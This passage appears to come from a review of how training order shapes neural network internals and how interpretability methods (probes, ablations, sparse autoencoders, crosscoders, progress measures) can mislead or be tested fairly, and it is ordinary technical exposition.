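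The share of training sentences that broke the rules stayed at 40% on the balanced schedule and rose from 5% to 80% on the imbalanced one. A linear rise would average 42.5%, but the researchers first held the share at 5% for a period and chose the final level so that the average was also 40%. If the final level was exactly 80%, the initial period would need to last about 53 of the 800 epochs. All the networks then trained for 200 epochs on sentences that followed the rules.

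After this fine-tuning, the networks almost never broke a rule in sentences they wrote themselves, whichever schedule they had followed. The researchers also gave them unfinished sentences that called for a particular rule, such as one that named Alice and stopped just before her job. On these, the networks from the balanced schedule gave more probability to answers that broke the rule, a difference that a developer would have missed by reading only the networks' own sentences.

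The researchers also reversed the imbalanced schedule, so that rule-breaking sentences were common at first and rare later. Just before fine-tuning, these networks followed the rules better than networks trained on the original imbalanced schedule. After fine-tuning, they followed the rules worse, about as badly as networks that had seen 80% rule-breaking sentences throughout. Networks trained on the original schedule did about as well as those that had seen 5% throughout. Since both schedules used the same overall mixture of sentences, this is good evidence that order affected what fine-tuning could achieve.

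The evidence about internal structure is less decisive. To complete Alice's job correctly, a network has to carry information from her name to the end of the sentence. The first layer attended more to the name in networks trained on the imbalanced schedule than in those trained on the balanced one, and blocking this attention increased rule-breaking more. Copying the first layer's attention output from a sentence that triggered a rule into one that didn't also had a stronger effect in the imbalanced networks. Bruijns and colleagues conclude that early practice on rule-following sentences concentrates the processing of the rules in the first layer.

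This fits another of their findings, that the first layer's attention weights settle earlier than those of later layers, so early data might have a lasting effect on that layer in particular. But a network that follows the rules more reliably has more rule-following to lose when ablated, so some of the larger effect could reflect better performance. The reported ablations and patching also don't include the reversed schedule, which would be the cleanest comparison.

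### Learning the parts alongside the whole

A curriculum can also exist within each input. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) studied inputs in which examples of two simple tasks come before examples of a harder task that combines them. The inputs came in random order over training, so the curriculum was only in the order of examples within each input.

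The simple tasks were to calculate a^x and b^x, and the harder task was to calculate b^(a^x). All the answers were remainders after division by a prime number P. The training examples included x and the answer but not a or b, so the network had to infer these.

In the harder task, if P = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and x = 2, the exponent is 3² = 9. The remainders of powers of 5 after division by 7 repeat every six steps, so the exponent can be reduced to 9 − 6 = 3. The answer is the remainder of 5³ = 125 after division by 7, which is 6. A network that solves the task in these steps should represent the reduced exponent, 3, somewhere inside.

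Lee and colleagues used eight-layer transformers and P = 59. A typical curriculum sequence contained ten examples of each simple task, then four of the harder one. The comparison networks trained on the same kinds of examples, but with only one task per sequence. The researchers also matched how much each task counted in the loss, so the networks differed mainly in which examples appeared together.

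Both kinds of network became quite accurate on combinations of a and b that they hadn't seen in training. The curriculum networks made fewer errors and could often solve the harder task before seeing any examples of it in the sequence. Linear probes recovered the intermediate value and b from the curriculum networks' activations during the harder task, most accurately in the fifth and sixth layers. The same probes did much worse on the comparison networks.

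To check whether the networks used this information, the researchers also tried sequences in which the simple examples used different values of a and b from the harder ones. Curriculum networks trained with only four or eight harder examples per sequence failed on these sequences, and more examples of the harder task didn't help. These networks seem to have depended on combining the simple tasks.

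The result changed with the proportion of simple to hard examples. Networks trained with four examples of each simple task and 16 of the harder one could use a mixture of strategies. They combined the simple tasks to answer the first hard question, when they had no earlier examples of the hard task, and then relied more on such examples as they appeared. These networks had learned to solve the harder task from examples before they learned the simple tasks, whereas networks trained on the ten-ten-four sequences learned the simple tasks first.

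This is evidence that the arrangement of data can change how a network computes an answer, even when the individual examples are matched. It is weaker evidence about order, because in the main comparison the simple tasks both came before the harder task and shared a sequence with it, whereas the comparison networks never saw them together. Having the harder task and its component tasks in one sequence may have mattered more than seeing the component tasks first. Lee and colleagues also ran the main experiments with only two data seeds, and they acknowledge that establishing the mechanism would require causal interventions on the network's components.

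### When starting small distorts the result

In an experiment with colours, a staged curriculum produced less orderly structure than the researchers expected. They trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on colours given as amounts of red, green and blue. They added loss terms to encourage it to arrange the colours internally by hue, saturation and brightness, so that the hues formed a wheel.

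Training began with six colours: red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. The researchers then added the hues in between, followed by paler and darker colours. They expected the first six to set the shape of the colour wheel and the later ones to fill it in, but in about a quarter of the runs the wheel crumpled, leaving colours out of order. This began while the network was training on only the six colours. New colours could also distort the arrangement unless the researchers introduced them gently.

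Training on every colour from the start worked better. The colours consistently formed a smooth sphere, and the result depended less on the random seed. The researchers suspect that the network's structure had formed around six unrepresentative colours and was then hard to change. If so, early experience had a lasting effect on structure, as the shaping claim predicts, but the effect was harmful.

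The successful runs also applied the extra loss terms differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curriculum. One of the original terms pushed colours apart in straight lines while another pulled them back onto a sphere. Such conflicts could have caused some of the instability. In a separate comparison, introducing new data gradually instead of in steps made almost no difference to the final arrangement.

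In the copying experiment, every network was trained on both tasks from the first epoch, even when one task made up only 10% of the sequences. The colour network, by contrast, began training without most of the colours it would later need, which may be why it settled on an arrangement that didn't fit later data.

A narrow start can still help when the later data fits what the network has already learned. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), networks that trained first on a subset of individuals and then on all of them ended up knowing more facts. The form of the task stayed the same, so a mechanism for recalling facts about the first individuals would also work for the rest. The paper calls the result preliminary, and it doesn't show whether the recall mechanism became any tidier, only that the networks learned more.

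### Finishing one task before starting the next

In the most extreme schedule, a network learns one task before starting another. People often learn well this way. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) reports that brain scans of people who had practised two tasks in separate blocks showed separate patterns of activity for the two tasks. Ordinary neural networks trained in blocks, however, tend to show *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning the second task erases what the network learned from the first.

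The effect of training order can depend on the learning rule. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2022) used a mechanism that strengthens links between a task signal and the units active at the same time. With it, block training produced more units that responded to only one task than mixed training did. The schedule alone can't explain these extra single-task units, since standard networks would probably forget earlier tasks on a similar schedule.

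The effect of training order also seems to depend on how much the tasks conflict. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) compared block and mixed training on two tasks. When the tasks required compatible responses, both schedules led to similar accuracy and similar *synergy*, a measure of how much information comes only from combining two inputs. When the tasks conflicted, networks trained in blocks partly forgot the first task and ended with lower synergy. The two copying tasks also conflict, since the same string needs different answers under different rules. Sentences that follow a rule likewise conflict with sentences that break it.

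### Experiments in which order made little difference

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) gave people and small transformers a task with seven images and seven labels arranged in a ring. The correct label was always three steps clockwise from its image, so a learner could either discover this rule or memorise the label for each image.

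Whether learners applied the rule or memorised labels depended heavily on how often images repeated. An image's frequency was proportional to 1/rank^α, so with α = 0 all images were equally common, and with α = 4 the most common appeared 16 times as often as the next. Transformers trained with α = 0 applied the rule almost perfectly to new images. With α above 1, they memorised labels and scored about 10% on new images, the level expected by chance. People showed a similar pattern, and a suitable mixture of repeated and varied images let people and transformers learn both strategies.

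People did better when the varied examples came early, but the transformers didn't. In the copying experiments, however, a changing schedule had a large effect on small transformers. The two results are compatible, because making examples more varied at first is different from giving one of two conflicting tasks a head start. But they suggest that results from one kind of curriculum shouldn't be applied to another.

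Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia language models of 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens of ordinary text, in random order and in three sorted orders. They sorted the text by the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. At 1 billion weights, they compared random order with one sorted order. Every version of a model used the same samples.

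To look for developmental stages, the researchers summarised the weights at each checkpoint with 14 measurements, such as their overall size, and fitted a statistical model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five phases. Under all four training orders, the models with 14 million weights passed through a shared set of phases and differed mainly in how long they spent in each. This is evidence against the idea that these curricula create new stages, but the measurements are coarse and might not detect a change such as two tasks moving into different components.

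One measurement did respond to order. The matrix that converts a model's final activations into scores for each token has a set of *singular values*, which describe how strongly it acts along different directions. If p_i is the share of the total belonging to the i-th of r values, the *singular entropy* in the paper is

H = Σ p_i · log(r · p_i)

With two equal values, H is 0. If one has 90% of the total and the other 10%, H is about 0.37. A higher H means a few directions dominate. In models of up to 160 million weights, H rose sharply late in training with random order but stayed lower with the sorted orders. At 410 million weights, the difference nearly disappeared.

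When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb ordering for one small model, much of the original order's accuracy advantage disappeared, so direction mattered. The model's singular entropy still ended well below that of the model trained on randomly ordered data. Sorting the data also changed when each source appeared in training. For example, ordering by word frequency put much of the computer code early and much of the general web text late. The effects may therefore come from the order of the sources rather than the difficulty of the language.

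### What an effect of order requires

Training order can leave evidence in a network without reorganising how it solves tasks. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a language model with 1 billion weights on several datasets in turn, each about different entities. Linear probes on its activations could then distinguish entities from earlier and later datasets, even after further training on a mixture. When the researchers trained the model again on an early dataset, its entities moved to the "most recent" position. Probes like these can help recover part of a model's history from its final state, but this result doesn't show that the model handles the datasets with different circuits.

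There is fairly strong evidence that a training schedule can change the circuits small transformers learn for conflicting tasks. In the copying experiment, the separate routes were still there after 30 epochs of equal practice at the end of training. But the first experiment leaves open whether the order of the data or the unequal mixture produced this result, and the second, which fixes the mixture, has stronger evidence about behaviour than about structure. None of these experiments shows that sorting ordinary text by difficulty gives a language model more separate circuits.

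For the maze agent, this suggests starting training with mostly examples of one goal and some of the other. The designer would first need episodes in which the two goals require different actions, since training only on red diamonds can't separate them, whatever the order.

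## Is tidier structure easier to interpret, and how would one tell?

In the copying experiment, networks with partly separate routes for the two tasks could learn to refuse one task with less damage to the other. That makes them easier to modify, but it doesn't show that anyone would understand them better. People who call a network "tidy" or "legible" may have any of three properties in mind:

- *Separate abilities*: the network performs different tasks in different components.
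- *Single-meaning features*: each feature stands for one thing, such as "red", whenever it is active.
- *Predictive explanations*: someone who has studied the network's internals can say what it will do on new inputs.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding in terms of prediction and control, so separate abilities and single-meaning features matter mainly if they help people predict or control the network.

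Even when a network has separate circuits for separate abilities, an analyst's explanation of those circuits may not predict what the network does on new inputs. Suppose the maze agent has one circuit for avoiding walls and another for approaching its goal. When an analyst silences the goal circuit, the agent wanders but still avoids the walls. The goal circuit responds to any large patch of red, but red diamonds were the only objects in the training mazes. The analyst sees that the circuit is active whenever a red diamond is in view and labels it "diamond detector". That label fits every training maze, but it would lead the analyst to predict, wrongly, that the agent ignores a red cross.

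A model's behavior can be predictable even when its structure is untidy. Someone who knows that a parentheses model only counts opening and closing parentheses can predict that it will accept "))((", even if the counting is spread across components that also do other things. Features with a single meaning don't guarantee that anyone can predict what a network will do, since it could have perfect features for "red" and "diamond" and combine them in a way that nobody can follow.

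### Neurons that respond to one class

Neurons in image classifiers that respond mostly to one class, such as dogs, once looked like a promising place to find single-meaning features. The usual measure is the class selectivity index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to dogs scores 1.

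Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need such neurons. They added the average selectivity to the training loss:

total loss = classification loss − α × average SI

A positive α rewards selective neurons and a negative α penalises them. Each setting was tested on 20 networks trained with different seeds. In networks that classified small photographs, a moderate penalty reduced selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty cut selectivity to 0.12, with accuracy not significantly different from the original. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the lowest setting, and at a high setting accuracy fell to about 25%.

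Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had only moved selectivity from single neurons to combinations of them. The most selective combinations they could find had become less selective too.

In two other networks, reducing selectivity did not improve performance, though large reductions did little harm. So it is a little too strong to say, as later writers sometimes do, that this work shows selective neurons damage performance. The index also misses many features that people would find easy to understand. A neuron that detects fur has one clear meaning, but it gets a low score because many kinds of animal have fur.

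In the early and middle layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the selective neurons that remain after training seem to be left over from a brief period when the network needed them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) followed selectivity through 90 epochs of training. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell over the next few in all but the last group of layers. Penalising it from the start caused lasting harm to accuracy, but the same penalty did little harm if it began after the first epoch.

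Someone with only the finished network could discover that removing selective neurons from those layers does less damage than removing random ones, but checkpoints also suggest why the selective neurons are there. This is also a reason for caution about the shaping claim, because a researcher who compared curricula by counting selective neurons would be counting parts that contribute little to the finished network, and might give the best score to a network that had barely begun training.

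### Plausible features in untrained networks

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features in combinations of neurons, so the problems with selective neurons don't necessarily apply to these features. They often score the features automatically. One language model reads text that activates a feature and writes an explanation, such as "words for red things". A model then reads the explanation and passages with certain words marked, and predicts whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means the model separates correct from incorrect markings perfectly.

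In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random weights. The random copies could not predict text at all, but in the largest models their features scored about as well as those of the trained models. As a check, the researchers replaced every word in the input with fresh random numbers, and the scores dropped almost to chance.

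A likely reason is that text already has a simple structure, which a random network partly preserves. A feature that is active only on the word "red" is easy to explain, whether or not the network has learned anything about colour. Heap and colleagues found that this was roughly how the models differed. If p_i is the share of a feature's activation that falls on word i, its entropy is

H = −Σ p_i · log p_i

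A feature that is active only on "red" has an entropy of 0. One that is equally active on "red", "scarlet", "crimson" and "ruby" has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract. In the random models, features in later layers were still active on only one or a few words.

Trained and random models did get clearly different scores at the smallest model size, and Heap and colleagues cite work on chess models in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure after training. So the scores can reflect what a network has learned. But a comparison of two curricula should include a random network, because if it scores as highly as the trained ones, the scores can't show that either curriculum made learned structure easier to interpret.

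### What a probe needs for comparison

The same caution applies to linear probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. In the paper's demonstration, a probe used the activations of a language model with random weights to predict, better than chance, whether film reviews were positive or negative.

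One safeguard is a *control task*, in which the same kind of probe has to learn arbitrary labels. A researcher might give each maze object a random label and train a probe to recover it. If the probe reaches 90% accuracy on colour and 85% on the random labels, most of its success probably comes from its capacity to memorise. If its accuracy on the random labels is only 55%, the activations probably make colour easy to read.

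Random networks are a different control, showing how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the input and the architecture alone. *Dead Salmons* also suggests partly trained checkpoints as controls, which could help show when the information became available. None of these comparisons shows whether the network uses the information.

### One neuron, several meanings

Explanations can also fail because researchers look at too narrow a range of inputs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. They took about 625,000 sentences from four collections of text and found the ten sentences in each collection that activated a given neuron most.

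In text from a question-and-answer website, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who had looked at only one of these collections would probably have been confident about the neuron's meaning.

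The researchers then read sets of ten sentences and recorded any pattern, without knowing whether a set came from the top of a ranking or from a random draw. Two people judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Most active for a neuron | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 82% |
| Random draw | 14% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT's activation space looked as meaningful as individual neurons. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of sentences. The researchers also found some directions along which particular words became steadily more or less common, so the apparent meanings weren't all illusions.

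When researchers compare curricula, the data they use to inspect the networks can affect the result as much as the networks themselves. If each network's features look meaningful only on the text it saw last, a researcher who inspects both on the same dataset may wrongly conclude that one curriculum made its network easier to interpret.

### Small circuits and many explanations

Researchers who want to explain a whole behaviour often look for the smallest circuit that reproduces it. One measure of how well it does so is

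circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network agree)

If 12 components out of 400 reproduce the behaviour with no error, an analyst has much less to study. Circuit size is therefore a natural measure of legibility, but an analyst cannot tell from it how hard the 12 components are to understand, or whether another 12 would have worked as well.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked how many explanations fit networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their first example computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. There are many ways to build XOR out of simpler operations, including

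(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The network had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers found 85 circuits inside it that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they could label a circuit's units with logical operations in about 536 ways that were consistent with the activations. That gives more than 45,000 explanations of the same network, most of them incompatible with one another.

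They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and searching the network for places that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

The problem grew with network size, from a median of 38 circuit explanations with two units in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Choosing only the simplest circuits still left more than one explanation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations. This suggests that what a network is trained on can affect how ambiguous it is, but the experiment didn't test the effect of training order.

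These are toy networks, and the explanations could use only logical operations, so the numbers don't apply to language models. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a more relaxed view, that several explanations are acceptable if each one predicts the network's behaviour. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to know the outputs, but two explanations can predict all the same outputs and still predict different effects from silencing a particular unit.

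### How specific is an ablation?

Ablation seems to offer a more direct way to measure separation. Suppose removing one component reduces an agent's success with red objects from 95% to 40%, but its success with other objects only from 95% to 90%. The effect of the ablation is then fairly specific to red objects.

Redundancy can hide the effect of removing a component, because another component may compensate for it. Removing both would reveal this, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly. Removal can also have unexpected effects. Leavitt and Morcos cite work in which removing a neuron selective for one class sometimes reduced accuracy on a different class, while gains on other classes left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

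A specific ablation can also reflect a default behaviour, as it may partly have done in the copying networks. Even a perfectly specific ablation would show only that the goal circuit in the earlier example controls approaching, and the analyst would still be wrong about what the agent approaches.

### Testing explanations on new inputs

The most direct way to test an explanation is to use it to predict behaviour on inputs that differ from the ones used to find it. Biderman and colleagues recommend changing the inputs so that the proposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts fail. An analyst who thinks the maze agent detects diamonds should predict what it will do with a blue diamond and a red cross before anyone runs the test.

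A high score is not enough by itself, because some networks are easy to predict without looking inside. Anyone who has watched an agent that always turns left can predict its next turn. A second group of people should therefore make the same predictions from examples of behaviour alone. The value of the explanation is then

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy from behaviour alone

If the two groups score 80% and 70%, the explanation adds 10 percentage points. The result depends on who chooses the new inputs, and the test can't cover situations that nobody thinks of. It also requires a lot of human time. Still, the test measures the property that matters most for the shaping claim, whereas circuit size, ablation and probes measure things that may contribute to that property.

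### Designing a fair test

A fair test of the shaping claim, with two groups of networks that differ only in training order, could work like this:

1. Choose a task that networks can learn in more than one way, such as the parentheses task, and an architecture that solves it reliably.
2. Give both groups exactly the same examples, the same number of times. One group gets them in an orderly sequence and the other in random order.
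3. Give both groups the same final stretch of mixed data, in the same order, so that any difference is not just an effect of the most recent examples.
4. Train many pairs of networks, with the same starting weights within each pair.
5. Before looking at any results, fix the measures, the new inputs and the size of difference that would matter.
6. Remove all information about training, add some random networks as a check, and give the collection to analysts who don't know which group each network came from.

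*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that many optimisers keep a running average of recent gradients, so the effect of a curriculum can be mixed up with what the optimiser carries over from earlier data. The final stretch also deals with this problem.

The number of pairs depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. If d is the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences, then for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold they need about

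n ≈ 7.85 / d²

A d of 0.5 requires about 31 pairs, and a d of 0.2 requires about 196. These numbers are feasible for small transformers but not for large language models.

The two groups should also reach about the same final loss. Otherwise the test may compare a network that has learned the task with one that hasn't. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) gives an extreme example from arithmetic with remainders. Networks that saw the examples in either of two fixed orders got 99.5% of new problems right, while those that saw the same examples reshuffled every epoch got 0.30%. The successful networks represented numbers with repeating waves, and the main frequency depended on the order of the examples, regardless of the seed. If other researchers can reproduce this, it will be striking evidence that order affects structure. But it doesn't show whether order can make one working network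 easier to interpret than another.

Researchers can't hold the loss fixed without changing how long each network trains. They could keep only the runs that reach a certain loss, but then one group may consist of unusual networks, as with the 22 successful balanced networks in the copying experiment. It would be better to choose a task that nearly every run learns under either order, and to report all the runs.

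If analysts' explanations had a clearly larger gain for the networks trained in an orderly sequence, on several kinds of new input, that would strongly support the shaping claim. If those networks had more separate circuits but the gain was the same, training order would affect their structure without making it easier to interpret. A third group, trained on the same stages in reverse, would show whether the particular sequence matters or whether any division into stages helps.

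Nearly equal gains would count against the claim if the test was large enough to rule out any difference that matters. A null result from five pairs would mean very little. One failure also wouldn't settle the question for every task, since order seems to matter more when tasks conflict.

### How close existing experiments come

A search found no published test that meets all these conditions, although several experiments meet some of them. Both experiments by Bruijns and colleagues looked at internal structure, but the first didn't fix the mixture of tasks and the second didn't match the networks' performance.

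Other researchers controlled the data well but measured only performance. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) fine-tuned language models on fixed data, ordered from easy to hard and from hard to easy, and judged them by benchmark scores. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) gave language models the same early training examples in three orders. At a later checkpoint, their *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 7.67, 7.69 and 7.70, so the models predicted text almost equally well.

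Models like these would be a good starting point for a fair test because their performance is already closely matched. Researchers would need to train each kind with more random seeds, then ask analysts who don't know the training order to explain the models and predict their behavior on unfamiliar text.

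## How the growth of a concept is followed across checkpoints

To test the watching claim, researchers have to load old checkpoints, find the same concept in each one, and work out what made it grow. If the designer of the maze agent has 200 checkpoints and wants to know when the agent's movements came to depend on red, the designer must first decide which checkpoints to examine, what to measure in them, how to recognise the "red" feature after all the weights have changed, and what counts as the moment it appeared. The designer can then look for what came before the feature and test whether it helped cause the feature. A mistake at any step can produce a convincing but false account of how the feature developed.

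### Choosing the checkpoints

Analysing every checkpoint usually takes too much compute. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features through two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints: all 20 from before step 10,000, when networks change fastest, and 12 from the remaining 133,000 steps. Late in training, the checkpoints they used were about 13,700 steps apart.

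Wide gaps between checkpoints can hide structures that come and go. Tigges and colleagues found a head in Pythia models that copied names only from roughly step 2,000 to step 15,000 (at about 2 million tokens per step). Someone who compared step 1,000 with the final step would miss it. Gaps also limit how precisely a change can be dated. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so a feature that seems to appear "around step 1,000" may have formed several hundred steps earlier or later.

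Researchers can save effort by choosing checkpoints where something visibly changes. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, did this for three language models with about a billion weights each (Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM). They looked for jumps in accuracy on grammar questions and shifts in the models' middle-layer activations. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, so they chose checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion.

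These checkpoints cover the jump well, but almost 99% of training falls between the last two. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can affect the conclusions. In OLMo, for instance, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion.

### Choosing what to measure

The easiest thing to track is behaviour, but some scores make gradual learning look sudden. Suppose a model has to write a ten-token answer and gets credit only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p^10:

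| Chance of getting each token right | Share of answers entirely right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A model that improves steadily from 50% to 99% accuracy on single tokens seems to acquire an ability abruptly near the end when scored on whole multi-token answers. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes a dispute over whether this explains most sudden abilities. Some researchers call these jumps a mirage that disappears with a smoother measure, while others have found jumps that remain. A researcher who sees a jump should therefore check whether it also appears in a continuous measure, such as the probability the model gives to the right answer.

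To follow a concept inside the network, researchers can apply a linear probe at every checkpoint. The probe estimates the probability that the concept is present from the activations a:

p = sigmoid(w·a + b)

where w and b are the probe's own weights, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers have used probes to date when AlphaZero, a game-playing agent, learned various chess concepts.

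A researcher can train a new probe at each checkpoint to test whether the information is available in any direction, or apply one probe to every checkpoint to test whether it stays in the same direction. Ge and colleagues found that most features changed direction sharply early in training, around step 1,000, leaving their old and new directions nearly at right angles. A probe trained on a late checkpoint would therefore find almost nothing before step 1,000, even if the network had represented the concept all along.

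New probes avoid this error but can detect information too early. The maze agent receives its images in separate colour channels, so a probe for red would probably succeed at step 0, before the agent had learned anything. Researchers therefore need the untrained network as a baseline, as well as a control task at each checkpoint. Even then, a probe can't show when the agent starts to *use* red, because the probe's accuracy could stay the same throughout training while the agent's movements came to depend on that information.

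Researchers have to name a concept in advance to track it with behavioural scores or probes. The local learning coefficient (LLC) doesn't require this, but it indicates only that something changed, and researchers still have to find out what.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody has named, but training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint produces a separate list of features. Entry 512 in one list need not match entry 512 in the next. Matching features by direction is also unreliable when the directions rotate between checkpoints.

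A *crosscoder* is a single dictionary of features trained on several checkpoints together. For a token x in some text, let a_t(x) be the network's activations at checkpoint t. The crosscoder combines the activations from all the checkpoints into one list of feature strengths:

f(x) = σ( Σ_t E_t·a_t(x) + b )

It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from that shared list:

â_t(x) = D_t·f(x) + c_t

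Here E_t and D_t are the encoder and decoder weights for checkpoint t, b and c_t are constants, and σ sets weak or negative values to zero. Training minimises

loss = Σ_t |a_t(x) − â_t(x)|² + λ Σ_t Σ_i Ω( f_i(x)·‖D_t,i‖ )

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The term with λ penalizes the crosscoder for using many features at once, and Ω roughly counts the active ones.

The vector D_t,i is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t. Its length, the *decoder norm*, indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. If the maze agent has no "red" feature at an early checkpoint, a long vector would make the reconstruction worse and increase the penalty, so training shrinks it. Norms of 0.02, 0.05, 0.6 and 1.0 at four successive checkpoints would suggest that the feature formed between the second and third. Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present only when its norm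 was above 0.3, because absent features keep a small norm in the version they used.

They checked this interpretation by training a probe for each feature and checkpoint to predict from the activations whether the crosscoder's feature was active. Probe errors were smaller when norms were larger, with an average correlation of −0.87. This is good evidence that the norm measures how easy the feature is to read at a given checkpoint. But the probes' labels came from the crosscoder itself, so the check doesn't show that the network uses the feature.

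The shared list f(x) lets researchers compare checkpoints, but it assumes that a feature responds to nearly the same inputs throughout training. Suppose the maze agent's feature first responds to red and orange, then narrows to red. A crosscoder has no good way to represent one feature whose meaning changes. It might use two entries, one fading as the other grows, and a researcher could mistake this for one concept replacing another. Ge and colleagues observed split features, but rarely.

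### What the crosscoders found

The features that Ge and colleagues found were mostly of two kinds. Some already existed in the untrained network, dipped and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. The others mostly began to form around step 1,000, some gradually and some abruptly, and peaked at different times. Once formed, most lasted for a long time, with norms above the threshold in more than 60% of the checkpoints.

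The loss fell fast before step 1,000, even though few new features formed. The models were mostly learning how common each word is and which words tend to follow which. Their predictions quickly matched these statistics, and the loss approached the lowest value that the statistics alone allow. So a model can learn a lot before a crosscoder finds many new features in it.

Simpler features also had a weak tendency to peak earlier. Ge and colleagues asked a language model to rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings correlated at 0.31 with when each feature peaked. Squaring the correlation suggests that complexity accounts for about 10% of the variation in timing.

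To connect features to behaviour, they estimated how much each one contributed to a task:

contribution of feature i ≈ f_i × (rate at which the score changes with f_i)

One task was choosing the verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the nearest noun is singular but the verb has to be plural. Features for plural nouns formed first. Features that mark phrases such as "near the desk", or the ends of such phrases, came later, and three of these were each the main contributor at different points in training. Keeping just a few dozen features was enough to preserve the ability, and removing a few dozen was enough to destroy it.

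Bayazit and colleagues also wanted to know when features mattered for grammar. They estimated each feature's effect on the model's preference for the correct verb at three checkpoints, then divided each effect by the total of all three. If the effects are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, for example, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. These are some of their results for Pythia:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
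|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

Features generally shifted from detecting particular word pieces to detecting grammatical categories. This shift continued after 4 billion tokens, when accuracy had already levelled off. In BLOOM, early features often worked in only one language, and features shared between languages became more common later. Sharing increased most for languages in the Latin script. Most of the overlap between Hindi and the other languages came from features for punctuation and brackets.

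The "man" feature seems to stop mattering and then start again. This may be real, but the table only gives shares, so a share of 0.46 could represent a large effect or a small one. The effects are also estimated from gradients, and Bayazit and colleagues say such estimates don't strictly guarantee a causal relationship. They also found that most features with this pattern were hard to interpret.

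### Measuring progress towards a known mechanism

Researchers who understand the mechanism in a finished network can measure how much of it exists at each earlier checkpoint. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) did this for *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right.

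A one-layer transformer was trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest until about epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

The finished network turned out to add numbers by rotation, much as someone might add hours by turning the hand of a clock. It represents each number n as an angle 2πkn/113, where k is a frequency, and combines the angles of a and b to get the angle of a + b. Each candidate answer c then gets a score made up of terms of the form

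cos( 2πk(a + b − c)/113 )

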